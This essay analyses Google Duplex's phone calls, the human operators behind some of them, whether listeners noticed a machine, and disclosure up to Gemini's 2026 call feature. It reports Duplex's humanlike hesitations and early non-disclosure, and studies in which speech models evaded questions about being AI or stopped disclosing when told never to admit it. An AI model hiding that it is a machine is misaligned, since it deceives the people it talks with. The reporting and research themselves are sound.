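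In Turing's test, the judge knows that one of the two participants is a machine and can ask whatever seems most likely to expose it. The salon employee didn't know a machine was calling, and she asked only what she needed to know to make an appointment, the kind of conversation Google had trained Duplex for. She also had no human caller to compare it with, and Google picked her call after hearing how it went. Duplex's task was harder in one respect, because it had to speak, while Turing's machine only had to type.

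Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran an experiment much closer to Turing's. Participants chatted for five minutes with another participant and with one of four computer systems, then decided which was human. Random guessing would pick the machine half the time. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 model 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time. Since judges who were looking for a machine still mistook ELIZA for the human almost a quarter of the time, the reactions of two employees who weren't looking for one are weak evidence that Duplex could converse like a person.

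Feldman replied that Duplex might fail the test "once the conversation strayed into unsupported subject areas". Scott Huffman of Google more or less agreed when he told KQED that the system worked because it could do only "very narrow tasks".

Even in a test limited to bookings, the 2018 version of Duplex could not pass for human, as Lauren Goode showed with questions that any restaurant might ask. When she asked about allergies, in the passage that Gruber quoted, Duplex replied, "OK, so, 7:30." She offered 7:45, and it said 7:30 again.

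Duplex handled a similar question better a year later. When a restaurant manager in Albany, California, asked whether there would be any children in the party, it said it was booking for a client and was "not too sure", according to The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019).

### How often a person stepped in

Outsiders have had to rely mostly on Google's own figures for how often the software completed calls without human help. In June 2018, Google said it did so in four calls out of five. Gruber called that "a good batting average for a demo" but untenable for a product, because Google would need "an army of human operators" to support a feature that earned it nothing.

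In May 2019, when Duplex had reached many more phones, Google told The New York Times that humans started about 25 per cent of calls and intervened in about 15 per cent of "those that began with an automated system". On this wording, the 15 per cent applies only to the three-quarters of calls that the machine started, so about 64 per cent of all calls (0.75 × 0.85) were automated from start to finish.

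SlashGear's *Google Duplex Often Uses Humans To Make Its Calls* read the figures the same way. Digital Trends took both percentages as shares of all calls and got 60 per cent (100 − 25 − 15). Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019) also gave the 15 per cent without limiting it to calls that the machine had started. The Times got the figures from Google, so 64 per cent is the better estimate, but on either reading a person took part in more than a third of calls. According to Android Authority's *Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans* (2019), Google also told the site that a bot conducted roughly 75 per cent of calls. That figure matches the share of calls the machine started and seems to ignore those in which a person stepped in later.

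The drop from 80 per cent in 2018 to 64 per cent in 2019 does not necessarily mean that Duplex got worse. If the 2018 figure counted only calls Duplex started, the matching figure for 2019 is 85 per cent, a small improvement. Google also used human callers for reasons that had little to do with conversation. According to Android Authority, it checked whether the name on a booking looked like a prank, whether the user's phone number was foreign, and whether the restaurant was in a hotel. If a check raised doubts, a person could make the call instead. Such calls do not show how well Duplex talks, but they are still bookings that the software did not make.

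The Times also tried the service more than a dozen times. Several restaurants turned down the request because they took bookings only for large groups. Of the four bookings that succeeded, people made three. If each call had an independent 25 per cent chance of starting with a human, at least three out of four would do so only about 5 per cent of the time. But two of the three were at the same Tibetan restaurant on consecutive days. Valerie Nygaard, a Google product manager, said the company might have used a person there because it lacked signs that the restaurant took reservations. Google may well have used a person for the same reason on both days, so the test is too small to contradict its figure.

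Jerry Kaplan, who lectured on artificial intelligence at Stanford, compared the human callers to "the footnotes in the TV ad" that contradict its message. The comparison is fair to the stage demo, where Google didn't mention human help, but less fair to the company as a whole, because Leviathan and Matias described the operators in their post the same day.

By October 2020, according to Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, 99 per cent of Duplex calls were "entirely automated". This figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones because Duplex was now also phoning businesses to check their opening hours and whether they offered takeout, which is much easier than negotiating a table. The post reports over three million updates to business listings, compared with a little more than a million bookings since launch.

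How much this matters depends on the mix of calls. If every call that needed a person was a booking, and bookings made up a quarter of all calls, the 99 per cent figure would mean that people helped with 4 per cent of bookings. If bookings made up only one call in twenty, which is possible in a year when the pandemic kept many restaurants shut, it would mean that people helped with one booking in five, no better than in June 2018. These are worst cases, and Duplex had very probably improved, but Google gave no separate figure for bookings. It also did not explain whether "calls made by Duplex" included those that its call-centre staff had placed.

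### What Goode couldn't hear

Goode recognised the machine because it failed to understand her, but she couldn't tell by voice that the operator who completed the call was a person. After hanging up, she asked Nygaard to confirm that the operator "wasn't a human". Nygaard told her the operator was human.

Goode's mistake shows that a listener can be wrong about who is on the line. People who heard nothing suspicious in the keynote recordings therefore could not confirm Google's phrase "fully automatic", and their impressions can't replace Google's records of who was on the calls. One mistake doesn't give an error rate, and Goode had expected a machine throughout the call.

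The Times, which had told the restaurants about its test beforehand, came across the same problem in reverse. Jimmy Tran, a waiter at a Thai restaurant, took a booking from a man with an Irish accent, whose call showed up as "Google Assistant". When asked if he was a robot, the man laughed and said no. "It was perfectly human," Tran said. Google then confirmed that the caller was a person in a call centre. Jin Park, the manager who had asked about children, really had spoken to Duplex, and he described it in similar terms, saying, "It's like a real person talking."

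### Telling people that a machine is calling

The more human the voice sounded, the more it mattered whether the people who answered knew what they were talking to. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrible and so obviously wrong" in a tweet quoted by Scientific American's *Google's Duplex AI Scares Some People*. Scientific American later wrote that critics objected most to the receptionist not knowing she was speaking to a machine.

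The added hesitations made it look as though Duplex was meant to pass for human. Huffman denied that the "um"s were there to trick anyone, saying they help a conversation along. Gruber found this disingenuous, and asked why the Google Assistant didn't hesitate the same way with its own users, who knew what it was. He was less sure that the trick did any harm. The restaurant would have received a call anyway, and this one took no longer than a person's, so nobody lost anything, unlike players who unknowingly face a bot at online poker. But Tufekci's objection doesn't depend on such a loss, because a receptionist can fairly complain about being deceived even if the booking goes perfectly.

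On 10 May, two days after the keynote, Google promised to make the system identify itself. Meyer (2018) wrote in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* that the company had recognised the problem "belatedly". Two bills, one in Congress and one in California, would have required such disclosure, but Google's executives said that legal considerations had not been on their minds, according to the Daily Herald.

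Google kept the promise unevenly at first. At the June press sessions, Duplex called itself an automated booking service. In the early public calls that November, it mentioned Google at the start but said less plainly that it was a machine. Someone told only that a call came from Google could reasonably assume the caller was an employee. In the automated call that the Times witnessed in May 2019, Duplex again said explicitly that it was automated, and in 2020 Google wrote that "we always disclose" the automated system.

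In November 2026 Google built Duplex into Tasks, a feature of its Gemini assistant that runs errands for users. In Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*, Leviathan, Matias and a colleague said that the technology had worked "behind the scenes" in other Google products since 2018. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that the calls are available only in the United States, and not in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska.

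These calls open much more clearly than those in November 2018. *Gemini can take a later table* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the business hears that Google's AI assistant is calling on a recorded line. That addresses the complaints about secret machines and secret recordings before the conversation starts. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, gave an example from Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who announced the feature, in which Gemini phoned two car dealerships about his minivan and disclosed that it was AI. Businesses can also opt out of the calls.

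Google has also changed what happens when a conversation goes wrong. In 2018 a human operator could take over. GeekRadar reported that Gemini now ends the call and tells the user if a request falls outside the plan the user approved. This makes it less necessary for a human to step in unnoticed, but it doesn't show how often the calls succeed. Google's research post gave no success rate for bookings at noisy restaurants, which would be a fair test of how well the system listens.

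A company can also lose calls by disclosing that the caller is an AI. When Meta tested a similar service, businesses began to hang up once they realised they were talking to its Muse AI, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026). Meta then tried human contractors but gave that up too, because of privacy concerns and problems with some of the call-centre workers. People had hung up during Google's earliest Duplex trials, and Google blamed the robotic voice. Meta's experience suggests that a more natural voice won't prevent all hang-ups if people object to talking to a machine.

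### What a controlled test adds

Google's audience heard two machine calls and no human ones, so it couldn't test how well it could tell them apart. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with newer systems. They recorded volunteers in short conversations with nine voice systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and mixed these with conversations between people. In an online game, 397 participants listened and decided whether the second speaker was human or machine.

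Listeners took the voice systems for human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on the system. They mistook real people for machines 13 per cent of the time in English and 30 per cent in Chinese, so Goode's error was not extraordinary.

The experiment is more like the keynote than Turing's test, because the judges heard recordings, mostly under a minute long, and could not ask questions. Li and colleagues excluded conversations in which a system revealed what it was. They also evened out the pauses between speakers so that a slow connection would not reveal a machine, which means their results do not compare timing.

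People also rated the conversations on 18 features of human speech. The machines came close to humans in coherence and in remembering what someone had said. They did worse on rhythm and emotion, and rarely produced an "um" or an audible breath. Duplex in 2018 had almost the opposite strengths. Google had deliberately added hesitations to its speech, but the system couldn't follow a conversation outside its narrow domain.

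Another result supports judging the voice separately from the conversation. When the researchers had speech software read prepared dialogues, listeners took it for human more often than most of the live systems. Sounding human is apparently easier when the software doesn't have to listen and reply. But the judgments date from September 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the voice systems of late 2026. Listeners may be changing as well. Those most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time, against 64.2 per cent for the least familiar. A receptionist in 2018, who had probably never heard of such a caller, would have been easier to fool than most people now.

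Another experiment tested whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) gave models roles such as a bank's customer service agent, without any instructions about disclosure, and asked them questions that real people had written or recorded. The six speech models disclosed that they were AI in response to 10 to 57 per cent of direct questions, and Google's models were among the lowest. Evasive answers counted as failures to disclose, so the models did not necessarily claim to be human the rest of the time.

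Even among the best performers, disclosure fell to between 3 and 27 per cent when the researchers added a single instruction never to admit to being AI. The phrasing of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. *Disclosure By Design* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used synthetic voices to question speech models, which would have missed much of the variety in how people ask.

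Google has Gemini announce itself at the start of a phone call, so none of this shows that it hides its identity there, but it does show why the announcement matters. When people in *RealityTest* were asked what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a machine, only 31 per cent put the question directly, and 37 per cent did not explicitly probe at all. A receptionist who doubts a caller might therefore never ask, and might not get a straight answer if she did.
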